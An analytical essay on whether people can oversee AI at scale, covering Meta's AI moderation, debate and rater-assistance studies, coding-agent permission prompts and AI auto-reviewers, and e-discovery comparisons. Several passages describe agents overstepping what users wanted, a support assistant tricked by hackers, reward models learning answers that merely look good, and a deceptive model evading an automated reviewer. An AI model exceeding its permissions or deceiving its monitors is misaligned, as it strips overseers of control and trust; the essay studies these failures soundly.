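In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would automate less of its moderation. Its filters would focus on illegal and severe violations and would need much higher confidence before removing anything. The company would act on lesser violations only after users reported them. By August, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), it had cut its enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%.

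That is a large improvement, and Meta achieved it mostly by judging fewer posts. For years it had scanned for every kind of violation, but it decided to act on many of them only after a complaint. As a result, harmful posts can stay up if nobody reports them. Kayyali, a severe critic of automated moderation, nevertheless calls abolishing it on the largest platforms "a dangerous experiment".

Meta still made many mistakes. It reported that more than 90% of its removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct in the third quarter of 2025. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, gives the company's counts of false positives as over 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, which together come to about 570,000 a day.

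Those figures also allow a rough test of the necessity claim. They imply at least 490 million removals in the quarter, or 5.3 million a day. At two minutes each, about 30,000 moderators on duty every day could check all of them before they took effect. That would be very expensive and would delay urgent removals, but a workforce of that size exists, unlike the 12 million people needed to read everything. Meta needs software to find violations among billions of posts, but letting software also make most of the final decisions is a way to save money and time. Whether the savings are worth it depends on how well the software decides.

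Language models, the technology behind chatbots, have strengthened Meta's case on that question. An older classifier needs thousands of new examples whenever a rule changes. A language model can read the written rule together with the post and give a reason for its decision. Willner argues that this suits moderation better than relying on human memory, since nobody can apply a hundred-page policy to a thousand posts a day. He recalls asking 12 Facebook employees who had been reporting child abuse material for a year to decide separately which images to report. They agreed only about 40% of the time. A machine could easily be more consistent, but it could also make the same mistake every time.

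In March 2026, Meta announced that it would introduce such models "over the next few years" (Meta, 2026). It said that they worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, where its earlier systems had covered about 80 languages, and that they stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details, none of which a review team had caught. The change came much faster than the announcement suggested. By June, AI was doing half of the company's content review tasks, and Meta wanted to reach 90% by the end of the year, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*. The percentages are shares of tasks, not of jobs as the headline implies. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that the 90% target applies only to some types of content. It also reports an expected saving of billions of dollars a year, though Meta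 says that its reason for the change is quality.

Its main evidence is a set of tests in which the models made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Suppose human reviewers make 100 removals, 90 of them right. If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, the models would make about 108, 99 of them right, and precision would rise from 90% to 92%. That gain is modest, but the models would also find more violations, with fewer people looking at them.

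Results from the live platforms are consistent with a gain of about that size. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives precision at the end of June as around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so accuracy did not collapse as the models took over. Meta also credits the models with reducing nudity from 0.10–0.11% of what people view on Facebook to 0.07–0.08% in six months.

Meta measured all of this itself, and its method has been changing. Its reviewers label the samples used to measure prevalence, so when Meta changed how it trained them in 2025, the measured prevalence of several violations rose. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company is starting to use AI to measure prevalence too. If the models miss a kind of nudity both on the platform and in the samples, its measured prevalence will fall even though there is no less of it on the platform.

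A single software fault can also affect a whole platform at once. Late in 2025, a bug more than doubled Meta's false positives for what the company calls a very brief period. Hutchinson reports a different failure, in which hackers broke into about 20,000 Instagram accounts by tricking Meta's AI support assistant. Comparing a model with experienced reviewers on ordinary posts might not reveal either weakness.

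Some Meta employees think the change has gone much worse than the company's figures suggest. Heer quotes several who told the *Guardian* in November 2026 that layoffs had left "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports their complaints that the models miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. Meta responded with its test results. Both accounts could be true, because a model can make fewer mistakes on average but more in a particular language, such as Amharic. Meta could settle the matter by publishing its error rates for each language.

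The cuts also make errors harder to correct. One employee told the *Guardian* that even users who know someone at Meta now struggle to reach a person who can help with a difficult case. This could also be a problem for Meta, which trained its models partly on reviewers' past decisions on appeals, according to Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. If people decide fewer appeals, Meta will have fewer human corrections for training its next models.

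## Why do AI developers say people cannot oversee AI alone?

Companies that build language models depend on human corrections as much as Meta does. They use people's ratings of a model's answers to decide which behaviour to reinforce, and users catch some of the finished model's mistakes. But developers increasingly argue that people cannot do this work unaided. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI warn that the volume of AI-written code "quickly exceeds the limits of thorough human oversight". In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) worry more that each new model produces longer and more complex work.

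Hiring can help when there is too much work, but not when the work is too difficult for the people hired. "Scalable oversight" can refer to research on either problem, so Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, prefer "amplified oversight" for methods that help people judge work beyond their own ability.

### The price of a difficult judgment

The forum post *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that even the difficulty of judging an AI's actions is usually a matter of how long it takes. People could judge most of the actions if they investigated each one for long enough, but the AI takes far too many for that. On this view, L, the reviewing time per item, is usually finite but longer than anyone will pay for. If a senior engineer needs two days to establish that a code change contains no hidden weakness, a company can afford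 to check ten changes a month but not ten thousand.

Some actions may be so subtle that checking one would take more resources than the entire AI project, which makes the check impossible in practice. The post's author expects that checking the dangerous actions of the first very powerful models will take fewer resources than that, because those models may not be much smarter than people.

Each judgment takes time as well as money. The post calls the result of each check a label, and distinguishes throughput (how many labels of a given quality a budget buys) from latency (how long each label takes). Hiring more staff can raise throughput, but it does little to shorten the wait for an agent that needs approval before its next step. Late labels also make some kinds of training less effective. But if larger models learn more from each label, developers might need fewer labels and could spend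 far more on each.

More staff can help with difficult work, but probably not with all of it. Joe Carlsmith, who writes about automating AI safety research, separates work that people can test by experiment or formal proof from conceptual work, where they mostly have to think about whether an argument is right. Human researchers still disagree about which existing safety research is any good, and more hours from the same people may not settle that. Carlsmith also points out that people judge a colleague's work partly by what they know of how the colleague produced it, including whether he or she was honestly trying. They often lack that evidence about an AI, so they may need to check the same work more thoroughly when an AI wrote it.

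### What each method leaves to people

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training on human ratings, a model writes two answers to a request and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then adjust the first model until it produces answers that the reward model scores highly. People judge only a sample of answers, and the reward model extends their judgment, including its mistakes, to the rest, so if raters prefer answers that merely look good, the first model learns to write those.

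Anthropic's Constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, replaced human ratings of harmfulness with a model's choices between answers. The model first wrote an answer, criticised it against a written principle and revised it, and Anthropic trained the model on the revisions. A model then compared pairs of answers and chose the one that better fitted the principles. People wrote the principles and still rated helpfulness, but they no longer decided how a principle applied to each answer.

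In a third method, rater assistance, a person still judges each answer but first sees a critique or some evidence from an AI. The AI influences what the person notices, so the person's judgment is only partly independent of it.

In debate, two copies of a model defend opposite answers over several rounds, and a judge decides which is right. Developers can then reward the winner, which trains the model to convince the judge. The method relies on the hope that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. If so, a judge who could not have found the right answer alone may still recognise it once one debater has exposed the flaws in the other's answer. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI. If it is an AI, the individual decision involves no human judgment.

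### Do these methods help human judges?

Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested rater assistance on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model. Raters judged whether each sentence was accurate, and the researchers compared their verdicts with labels from more careful human raters. An AI with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time, while the ordinary raters were right 75.1% individually and 80.6% by majority vote.

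However, the AI was worse than people at judging the sentences it was unsure about. When the researchers accepted its judgment wherever its confidence exceeded 62% and gave people the other 280 sentences (15% of the total), accuracy rose to 89.3%, higher than either people or the AI achieved alone. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences, which slightly inflates the result, but a range of other cutoffs also gave higher accuracy than the AI alone.

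They then tried nine kinds of assistance on the difficult sentences. Only one significantly improved accuracy, from 69% to 73%. It showed raters the AI's search results and selected quotations without its reasoning or verdict. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict were very accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate than unassisted raters when it was wrong. The combined system reached 91.3% accuracy when raters saw only the evidence and several raters decided by majority vote.

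That benefit disappeared with practice. In a later round, unassisted raters from the same pool had improved to 82.7% on the full set. The evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the full output with the AI's confidence made them less accurate. Raters had also slowed from an average of about 25 sentences an hour in the first round to 13 across the experiments in the last. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from spending more time on each sentence, which would be consistent with the forum post.

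Shi and colleagues tried a similar division of work on a wider range of tasks, such as spotting deception and unsafe plans. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items. Majority verdicts from three unassisted people were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 65.3%, but they made different mistakes. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, while the reverse was true of 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would therefore have reached

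65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%

Nobody has that knowledge, and the researchers' attempts to approximate it mostly failed. Across 260 combinations of methods and tasks, even the best rule for choosing between the person and the AI averaged 0.3 percentage points worse than always using whichever was better overall. Jain and colleagues had relied on an AI whose confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy, but Sonnet's stated confidence was a weaker guide. It was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

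People agreed with the AI more when they had assistance, including when it was wrong. On the items Sonnet got wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time by themselves and 20.6% after seeing three candidate answers from Sonnet. Total accuracy hardly changed, because they also did better where Sonnet was right. Shi and colleagues do not treat these comparisons as proof that the assistance was the cause, and they chose tasks on which AI models do badly. But the pattern matches the Google DeepMind result, and it is a serious problem for oversight because a human checker is most valuable where the AI is wrong.

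The evidence on debate is somewhat better. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people without relevant expertise about obscure scientific and technological developments. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In the comparison condition, one AI adviser argued for a single answer, which was false in half the sessions, and the participant could ask it questions.

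| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, two debaters | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One judge, one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a majority vote of several judges | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate clearly made people more accurate, but they started out less accurate than a coin toss. Based on the percentages, about 92 people probably judged the debates alone, so the 95% range for their final accuracy would be roughly 48% to 68%. Votes were more accurate. Across the debate sessions, judges who were at least 85% confident afterwards were right three times in four, but they gave only 28% of the answers, so anyone who relied on them would need another way to judge the rest.

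*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar difference in an earlier experiment on claims about Covid-19. Debate produced a gain of 6.9 points, while a single adviser produced none. However, Carro and colleagues' review of past experiments suggests that debate helps most reliably when the debaters can see a text that the judge cannot, and a short debate made no difference to raters in the Google DeepMind study.

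Debate did not consistently help AI judges. It raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90%, but the accuracy of Google's small Gemma model fell from 72% to 48%. When several copies of one model discussed a case and only one had the right answer, that copy often switched to agree with the others. This happened less with panels of different models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises research that compared debate with three other ways of overseeing a stronger AI. Debate worked best for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the AI, but every method succeeded less often as the gap grew.

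### Why approving every step fails

These raters could spend several minutes on a sentence because no work was held up until they answered. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex run commands and change files on a user's computer. Until recently they dealt with the risk mainly by stopping to ask permission, sometimes hundreds of times a session. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of the requests. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they were not approving everything by reflex.

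A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve those too. Anthropic therefore tested this more directly. It had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code in a specially built environment and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

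Fatigue could explain that decline, but not why testers approved 83% of the dangerous commands near the start. They were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so careful engineers might do better. The requests may also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and problems with human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request showed a command without its effects. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking command to run a script also approves whatever the script contains.

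Asking for approval more often can therefore make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical systems, one that asks its user five times and another that asks hundreds of times. The second gives the user more opportunities to stop a malicious action, but by the three-hundredth request the user is likely to approve it without reading it. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and skipping review when they were short of time. A developer who takes these approvals as a sign of trust may give the agent more freedom than its users want.

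### What developers check instead

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. The developers did much of their supervision before the agent started, by listing things it must never delete, agreeing on a plan with it, and dividing large tasks into pieces small enough to test. They rarely watched it work and mostly reviewed the finished code. Whenever the agent fixed a mistake, they felt they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else. A change that goes through three rounds can therefore take three times as long to review.

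The developers coped by taking four kinds of shortcut. They checked the agent's plan and assumed it had followed the plan, treated passing tests as proof that the code worked, skimmed the code or the agent's summary, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One had shipped a feature in a programming language that was new to them a month earlier. Another took none of these shortcuts on serious projects and said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line."

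Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, and some are sensible. A good set of tests can find errors that a tired reader would miss. But agents sometimes write the tests too, and those tests may not catch an agent's misunderstanding of the task. The sample is small, and 12 of the 17 developers worked for the researchers' employer, Microsoft. The interviews took place in mid-2025, when these developers mostly gave agents short tasks. Agents now work for hours at a time, which makes it riskier to look only at the result.

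OpenAI's automated code reviewer is meant to help at this last stage. Trębacz and colleagues recognised that each comment it makes takes a developer time to check, so they want it to comment only when this is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

If a correct comment saves an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes ten more minutes, a comment is worth making when it has at least a 21% chance of being right. OpenAI accepted that the reviewer would miss somewhat more bugs so that developers would keep reading its comments. Developers changed the code after about 53% of the comments.

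### From prompts to automatic approval

The first remedy for constant requests for permission was a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where an agent can act freely because it can do little harm outside it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that sandboxing reduced Claude Code's requests by 84%. But the agent still has to ask when a task needs the internet or files outside the sandbox, as many do.

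Many users turned the requests off. Anthropic found that a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions began with permission checks disabled. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude somewhat more often, so at least some had switched from approving each step to intervening when something looked wrong.

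Agent developers then gave the approvals to another AI. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced a trial version of this feature in March, and OpenAI released a similar one for Codex, Auto-review, in April. Gomes and McPeak used the same argument about fatigue when they introduced a similar feature for the coding tool Cursor. In August Anthropic made automatic approval the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscriptions, and in October it said it would do the same in most of its Claude apps.

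Anthropic's version allows harmless actions, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project, without a check. A fast filter checks the others, and a slower check reviews what it flags. Both receive the user's instructions and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the explanations cannot lead them to approve an action. If an action is blocked, Claude looks for a safer way. It returns to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

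OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how auto-review affects people's workload. Of 10,000 agent actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and need no approval. Auto-review approves 713 of the other 720 and refuses seven. The agent finds another way in four of those seven cases and asks the user in the other three. Without auto-review, the user would have received 720 requests.

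Automation also has better safety figures, at least compared with ordinary users. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the company had shown its testers. It stopped 800 that the testers approved, while the testers stopped only six that it would have let through. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the gap is far too large for fatigue or bad luck to explain.

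The case for automatic approval is much weaker when the alternative is a careful engineer. Anthropic also tried the reviewer on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the reviewer missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In those misses, the reviewer usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, for example by treating a request to "clean up" some work as permission to overwrite its history. Anthropic concedes that a user who reads every request carefully may be worse off with automatic approval, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes.

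Users also lose some control. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) criticises commercial agents because often their only alternative to constant permission requests is an AI reviewer that users have little or no say over. Anthropic and OpenAI let users change some of the rules, and rules that users write themselves might be a middle way. However, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that a rule may not settle a later case, and the agent then has to ask anyway.

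### Who checks the AI reviewer?

If nobody knows how good the reviewer is, automatic approval only replaces the need to trust the agent with a need to trust the reviewer, which may share the agent's blind spots. OpenAI's code reviewer, for example, is the same underlying model as the agent whose work it checks.

Developers reply that they can test an AI reviewer on cases whose answers they already know. This is a strong reply to the argument from volume, because people prepare the cases only once, however many actions the reviewer later judges. Preparing a thousand cases at ten minutes each would take one person about a month. The same method works on people, and Anthropic's swapped command was such a test.

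For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and together they found 93. The seven errors that no system found were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information rather than inserted a mistake. That weakness would not have been visible in a single overall score. Litvak didn't count false positives, so a system could have scored 100 by objecting to every sentence.

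Tests can also lead to improvements. The safety organisation Apollo Research attacked Anthropic's reviewer with invented cases, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. On a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the strengthened reviewer caught about half of those the earlier version had missed. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Such tests are only as reliable as the answers used to score them. OpenAI tested its code reviewer on bugs that people had already found and confirmed, so the test could not show whether the reviewer's new findings were right. When work is too difficult for ordinary raters, researchers can use experts' answers. The Google DeepMind talk *Scalable Oversight* describes raters who are less accurate than their AI assistant, which is less accurate than expert fact-checkers. This works as long as some expert knows the answer, but experts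 may not agree on one in the conceptual research that worries Carlsmith.

A model that is trying to deceive its reviewer is even harder to test for, because it may behave differently from anything in the test. Trębacz and colleagues say Auto-review should not count as protection against such a model, which could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check actions.

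## Do people or machines judge better when there is too much to read?

Lawyers have been scoring document reviewers against known answers for decades. In American lawsuits, each side must give the other the documents it requests, a process called discovery, and a large company may have millions to search. Missing a document can hide evidence, and handing over too many can reveal a client's confidential legal advice, so researchers have measured both recall and precision for people and software.

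### A search that found a fifth

*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) studied document searches for the defence of a large corporate lawsuit, which involved just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages. Two lawyers made 51 requests for information, and paralegals searched for the answers with an IBM program that found documents containing chosen words. The lawyers considered it essential to the defence to find more than 75% of the relevant documents, and the paralegals kept searching until the lawyer who made the request was satisfied that they had.

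The researchers measured the results for 40 of the requests. On average, 79% of the documents a search returned were relevant (its precision), but the search found at most 20% of the relevant documents in the files (its recall). The lawyers saw only what the search returned, most of which was useful, so they had no reason to suspect that they were missing most of the relevant documents.

Blair and Maron blame the assumption that people can predict the words a useful document will contain. Someone who searches for "accident" will not find a letter that calls it "the events of last Tuesday". When the lawyers ran the searches themselves for five requests, they averaged 15% recall, compared with 11% for the paralegals, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

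Nobody in this study read the whole collection, though four people could have done so in about a year at a minute a page. The study therefore isn't evidence that human review is poor, although people sometimes cite it that way. It does show that people can't tell from what they have found how much they have missed.

### Reviewers who disagree

*Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010) tested how consistently people judge documents they have read. When Verizon and MCI merged, the US Department of Justice demanded documents, and 225 lawyers reviewed those that might be relevant. The researchers later gave a random sample of 5,000 to two new teams of professional reviewers. The teams disagreed about 1,487 of them. Of the documents that at least one team called relevant, both teams chose only 28%.

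Two companies also classified the documents with software. The table scores everyone against the original lawyers' choices.

| Reviewer | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Human team A | 49% | 20% |
| Human team B | 53% | 18% |
| Software C | 46% | 27% |
| Software D | 53% | 30% |

Roitblat and colleagues found that the software agreed with the first group of lawyers about as well as other people did. They concluded that it was "no less accurate" than a team of reviewers, but the first group may often have been wrong. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) rescored the human teams using rulings by Oot, a senior Verizon lawyer, on the documents they disagreed about. Recall rose to 77% and 84%, and precision to 61% and 56%. Changing the rulings used for scoring made far more difference than replacing the people with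 software. Oot's rulings could not be used to settle whether people or software did better, because one of the companies had used them to set up its system.

### Software-assisted teams against paid reviewers

Grossman and Cormack then made a fairer comparison, using a 2009 exercise run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from the collapsed energy company Enron for documents that answered invented legal requests. Law students or professional reviewers separately judged a sample of about 7,000 documents for each request. The teams could appeal those judgments to a senior lawyer. The judgments that resulted from this process were used to score both the teams and the reviewers.

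The table gives the results for five requests. The manual figures are estimates of how the reviewers would have done on the whole collection. Students judged the first two requests, and professionals judged the others.

| Subject of the request | Recall, with software | Recall, manual | Precision, with software | Precision, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | 78% | 76% | 91% | 5% |
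| Deals under an accounting rule | 67% | 80% | 88% | 27% |
| Financial forecasts | 87% | 25% | 69% | 13% |
| Destruction of documents | 76% | 37% | 84% | 26% |
| Football and gambling | 76% | 79% | 91% | 89% |
| Average | 77% | 59% | 85% | 32% |

The software-assisted teams clearly had better precision on average. Their advantage in recall was not statistically significant, though on two requests it was enormous.

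Even careful students could have had a precision of only 5% on the first request. The figures imply that only about 2,500 of the 836,165 documents were relevant. If the students wrongly marked 4% of the rest as relevant, they would have picked over 33,000 irrelevant documents along with about 1,900 relevant ones. Rare targets lead to many false positives whether a person or a classifier does the judging.

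Grossman and Cormack examined 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had rejected, and considered 65% of the rejections plain mistakes. For example, a reviewer looking for documents about fantasy football had rejected an email that said "You owe $80 for fantasy football." They judged that reviewers had misapplied the guidelines in another 31% of cases, and that only 4% were debatable.

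The comparison has some obvious biases. Cormack had taken part in the exercise with the University of Waterloo team, which handled four of the five requests, and the paper considers only two of the 11 teams, chosen because they seemed most likely to beat manual review. The lawyer who ruled on the appeals had also advised the teams on what was relevant. Other conditions favored the reviewers, who had more detailed guidance than the teams and whose mistakes counted as correct unless a team appealed. I would not rely on the exact size of the gap, but these biases are unlikely to explain a 53-point difference in precision.

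This was also not a victory of machines over people, because the Waterloo team used software to sort the documents but left the decisions to people. A person had looked at every document that the team handed over.

### How the software ranks documents

The Waterloo team began by searching for relevant documents and judging about 12,500 documents, at 22 seconds each. A program written to filter spam learned from those judgments which features distinguished the relevant documents, and scored every other document by how likely it was to be relevant. The team then judged about 50,000 more documents, starting with the highest scores, at three seconds each. The work took 118 hours for four requests. Reading the entire collection once, at a minute a document, would have taken almost 14,000 hours.

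In a later version of the method, called continuous active learning, the program keeps updating the ranking as people judge more documents. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) reports that the program can start from a short query or a single relevant document.

A ranking alone saves no work, because somebody has to decide where to stop reading. The usual check is to read a random sample of the documents that the team plans to discard. Suppose a team has found 9,000 relevant documents and is about to discard 980,000 others. It reads 2,000 of those and finds four relevant ones, or 0.2%. That suggests about 1,960 relevant documents among the discards, and so

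recall = 9,000 / (9,000 + 1,960) = 82%

Because the estimate rests on only four documents, the 95% range for the number missed is wide, from about 500 to 5,000, so recall could be anywhere from 64% to 94%. A larger sample would narrow the range. Even with this rough check, Blair and Maron's lawyers would have seen that their recall was far below 75%.

Lawyers now also use language models for discovery. Like Meta's models, these can work directly from written instructions, so the first step requires few or no examples from reviewers. Checking a sample of the discarded documents works just as well for a language model, because the check does not depend on how the software made its choices.

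### What persuaded the courts

In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), a sex discrimination case with about three million emails, New York magistrate judge Andrew Peck became the first American judge to approve this kind of review in a published opinion. Volume was one of his five reasons. The others were that the parties had agreed to the method, that it was better than the alternatives, that it was cost-effective and proportionate, and that the process was transparent. His evidence that it was better included Grossman and Cormack's article, which he had commented on in draft. The plan he approved required the defendant to read 2,399 of the discarded documents at the end. The plaintiffs objected that nobody had shown the method would be accurate enough, and Peck replied that it was too early to tell.

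The English High Court also approved software review in *Pyrrho Investments v MWB Property* (2016), where over three million documents remained after duplicates were removed. Master Matthews gave more weight to volume, since manual review would have cost at least several million pounds and the software a few hundred thousand at most. But he also found no evidence that software was less accurate than people, and some evidence that it was more accurate. He noted that the parties had agreed to use it and had time to try another method if it failed.

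In both cases, the volume of documents was a reason to look for an alternative to manual review, and studies of the accuracy of similar systems were a reason to accept the software. Neither judge had proof that it would work on the documents in his case. The New York judge also relied on a check to be done later.

### The same comparison on police video

*Artificial intelligence in police research* tries something similar with body-camera footage from a randomised trial of de-escalation training in Virginia Beach. Trained observers had watched hundreds of clips and found that officers who took the course repeated commands less often and were more likely to try to start a personal conversation. The researchers later gave the same footage to TrustStat, a commercial program that scores officers on qualities such as calm and respect. Its scores also showed that the training had worked.

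However, the two methods agreed only loosely about individual clips. The strongest correlation, between repeating commands and a low score for respect, was −0.38, so one measure accounts for about 14% of the variation in the other. TrustStat's scores did not show the specific improvements that the observers had found. Polis Solutions, which makes TrustStat, also designed the training and would not explain how the software calculates its scores. Such a program might help a department compare large groups of officers, but this evidence is poor support for using it to judge an individual officer.

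### When does a human check reduce errors?

These comparisons treat people and machines as alternatives. Governments more often promise a combination, in which the machine recommends and a person checks. Whether the check helps depends on how many errors the reviewer corrects and how many correct decisions he or she spoils. Let e be the machine's error rate, f the share of its errors that the reviewer fixes, and s the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if

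e × f > (1 − e) × s

Suppose the machine makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and the reviewer fixes 40% of them but overturns 5% of the correct decisions. The reviewer removes 40 errors and adds 45. If a better machine makes only 20 errors and the reviewer behaves the same way, the total goes from 20 to 61. A reviewer who accepts everything would do less damage, but would also be useless. (Errors can differ in gravity, of course, and it may be worth spoiling several good decisions to prevent one disaster.)

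Much of the evidence on real reviewers is discouraging. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight, and compares the tasks they give people with research on what people can do. This research counts failing to act when the system gives no warning as a form of automation bias. Training reduces this bias but does not remove it, and explanations of the machine's reasoning can make it worse.

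London police trusted a live facial recognition system too much, judging its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often override algorithms that recommend releasing defendants before trial, and they tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. The racial difference is good evidence that discretion can make decisions worse. The overrides alone are weaker evidence, since a judge may have had reasons that the algorithm did not account for.

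Green also claims that rules requiring oversight do harm when the oversight does not work, because they make it acceptable to use algorithms that nobody would otherwise trust. An agency can praise its algorithm's accuracy and, when somebody points out errors, reply that a person makes the final decision. Austria's public employment service, for instance, described its algorithm for assessing job seekers as objective and precise, but also as only a "second opinion".

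The rules can also shift blame onto the people who use a system. After Detroit police arrested a man because of an obviously wrong facial recognition match, their chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, though he had said himself that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators should have done better, but they were not the ones who decided to buy the system.

Green wants agencies to show in writing that an algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed human check works, and to get public approval before using it. He does not conclude that machines should decide alone. He is right to put the burden of proof on agencies, but he mostly compares human oversight with what its supporters promise. An agency also needs to know whether its staff do better with the algorithm than without it. Green acknowledges that algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate overall,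 even if they are bad at knowing when to reject it. He also cites a study of child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

### Rare errors are easy to miss

Reviewing a machine's decisions gets harder in one respect as the machine improves, because errors become rarer. Grossman and Cormack cite experiments by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2007), who had people search images for a target. Participants missed a much larger share of the targets when only 1–2% of the images contained one than when half did. People who rarely find a target become quicker to decide that there isn't one.

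Grossman and Cormack suspect that their comparison overstated the manual reviewers' performance for this reason, since the samples they judged contained a higher proportion of relevant documents than the full collection. The effect could also distort the check on discarded documents. In the example above, only 0.2% of the sample was relevant. If the readers found four relevant documents but overlooked another four, the team would calculate recall as 82% when it was actually about 70%.

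The same effect may help explain why Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session, after seeing dozens of harmless requests.

### Supervisors and AI-written police reports

A police sergeant who approves reports is the kind of human check these rules rely on. After their trial of Draft One found no significant time saving, Adams and colleagues tested whether it produced better reports. They recruited 92 police supervisors with an average of 21.8 years' responsibility for approving reports, and collected 354 ratings of 80 reports from a randomised trial. According to the ACLU, officers had written 20 of the reports with Draft One. The supervisors did not know which ones, and their guesses were no better than chance.

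They rated the AI-assisted reports about the same overall as the others but lower on accuracy. The difference in accuracy was enough to move an average report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. They approved about 22% of each kind.

The finding on accuracy is only suggestive. A result like it would arise by chance about 4% of the time if there were no real difference, and the researchers tested six qualities, so they had six chances of getting one. The AI-assisted reports were rated lower on all six, but the same people gave all the ratings, so the ratings don't independently confirm each other. The supervisors had not been at the scene, so they could judge only how accurate a report seemed.

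Adams and colleagues regard the equal approval rates as a failure of oversight, because supervisors noticed that the AI-assisted reports were less complete but approved them just as often. But the supervisors rejected nearly four in five reports of either kind, so they were not simply rubber-stamping them. And if a quarter of the ratings concerned AI-assisted reports, a study of this size could easily have missed a difference of several percentage points in approval rates.

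A more serious problem is that a supervisor cannot see some omissions. The audio that Draft One uses does not reveal that a witness was sweating or kept looking at the door. In the Just Science podcast *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), Adams says that a report records what the officer perceived as well as what people said, and that no language model can supply those perceptions. He has never seen an officer get into trouble in court over a misspelled word, but missing facts can cause trouble. A report may therefore be more polished but less useful.

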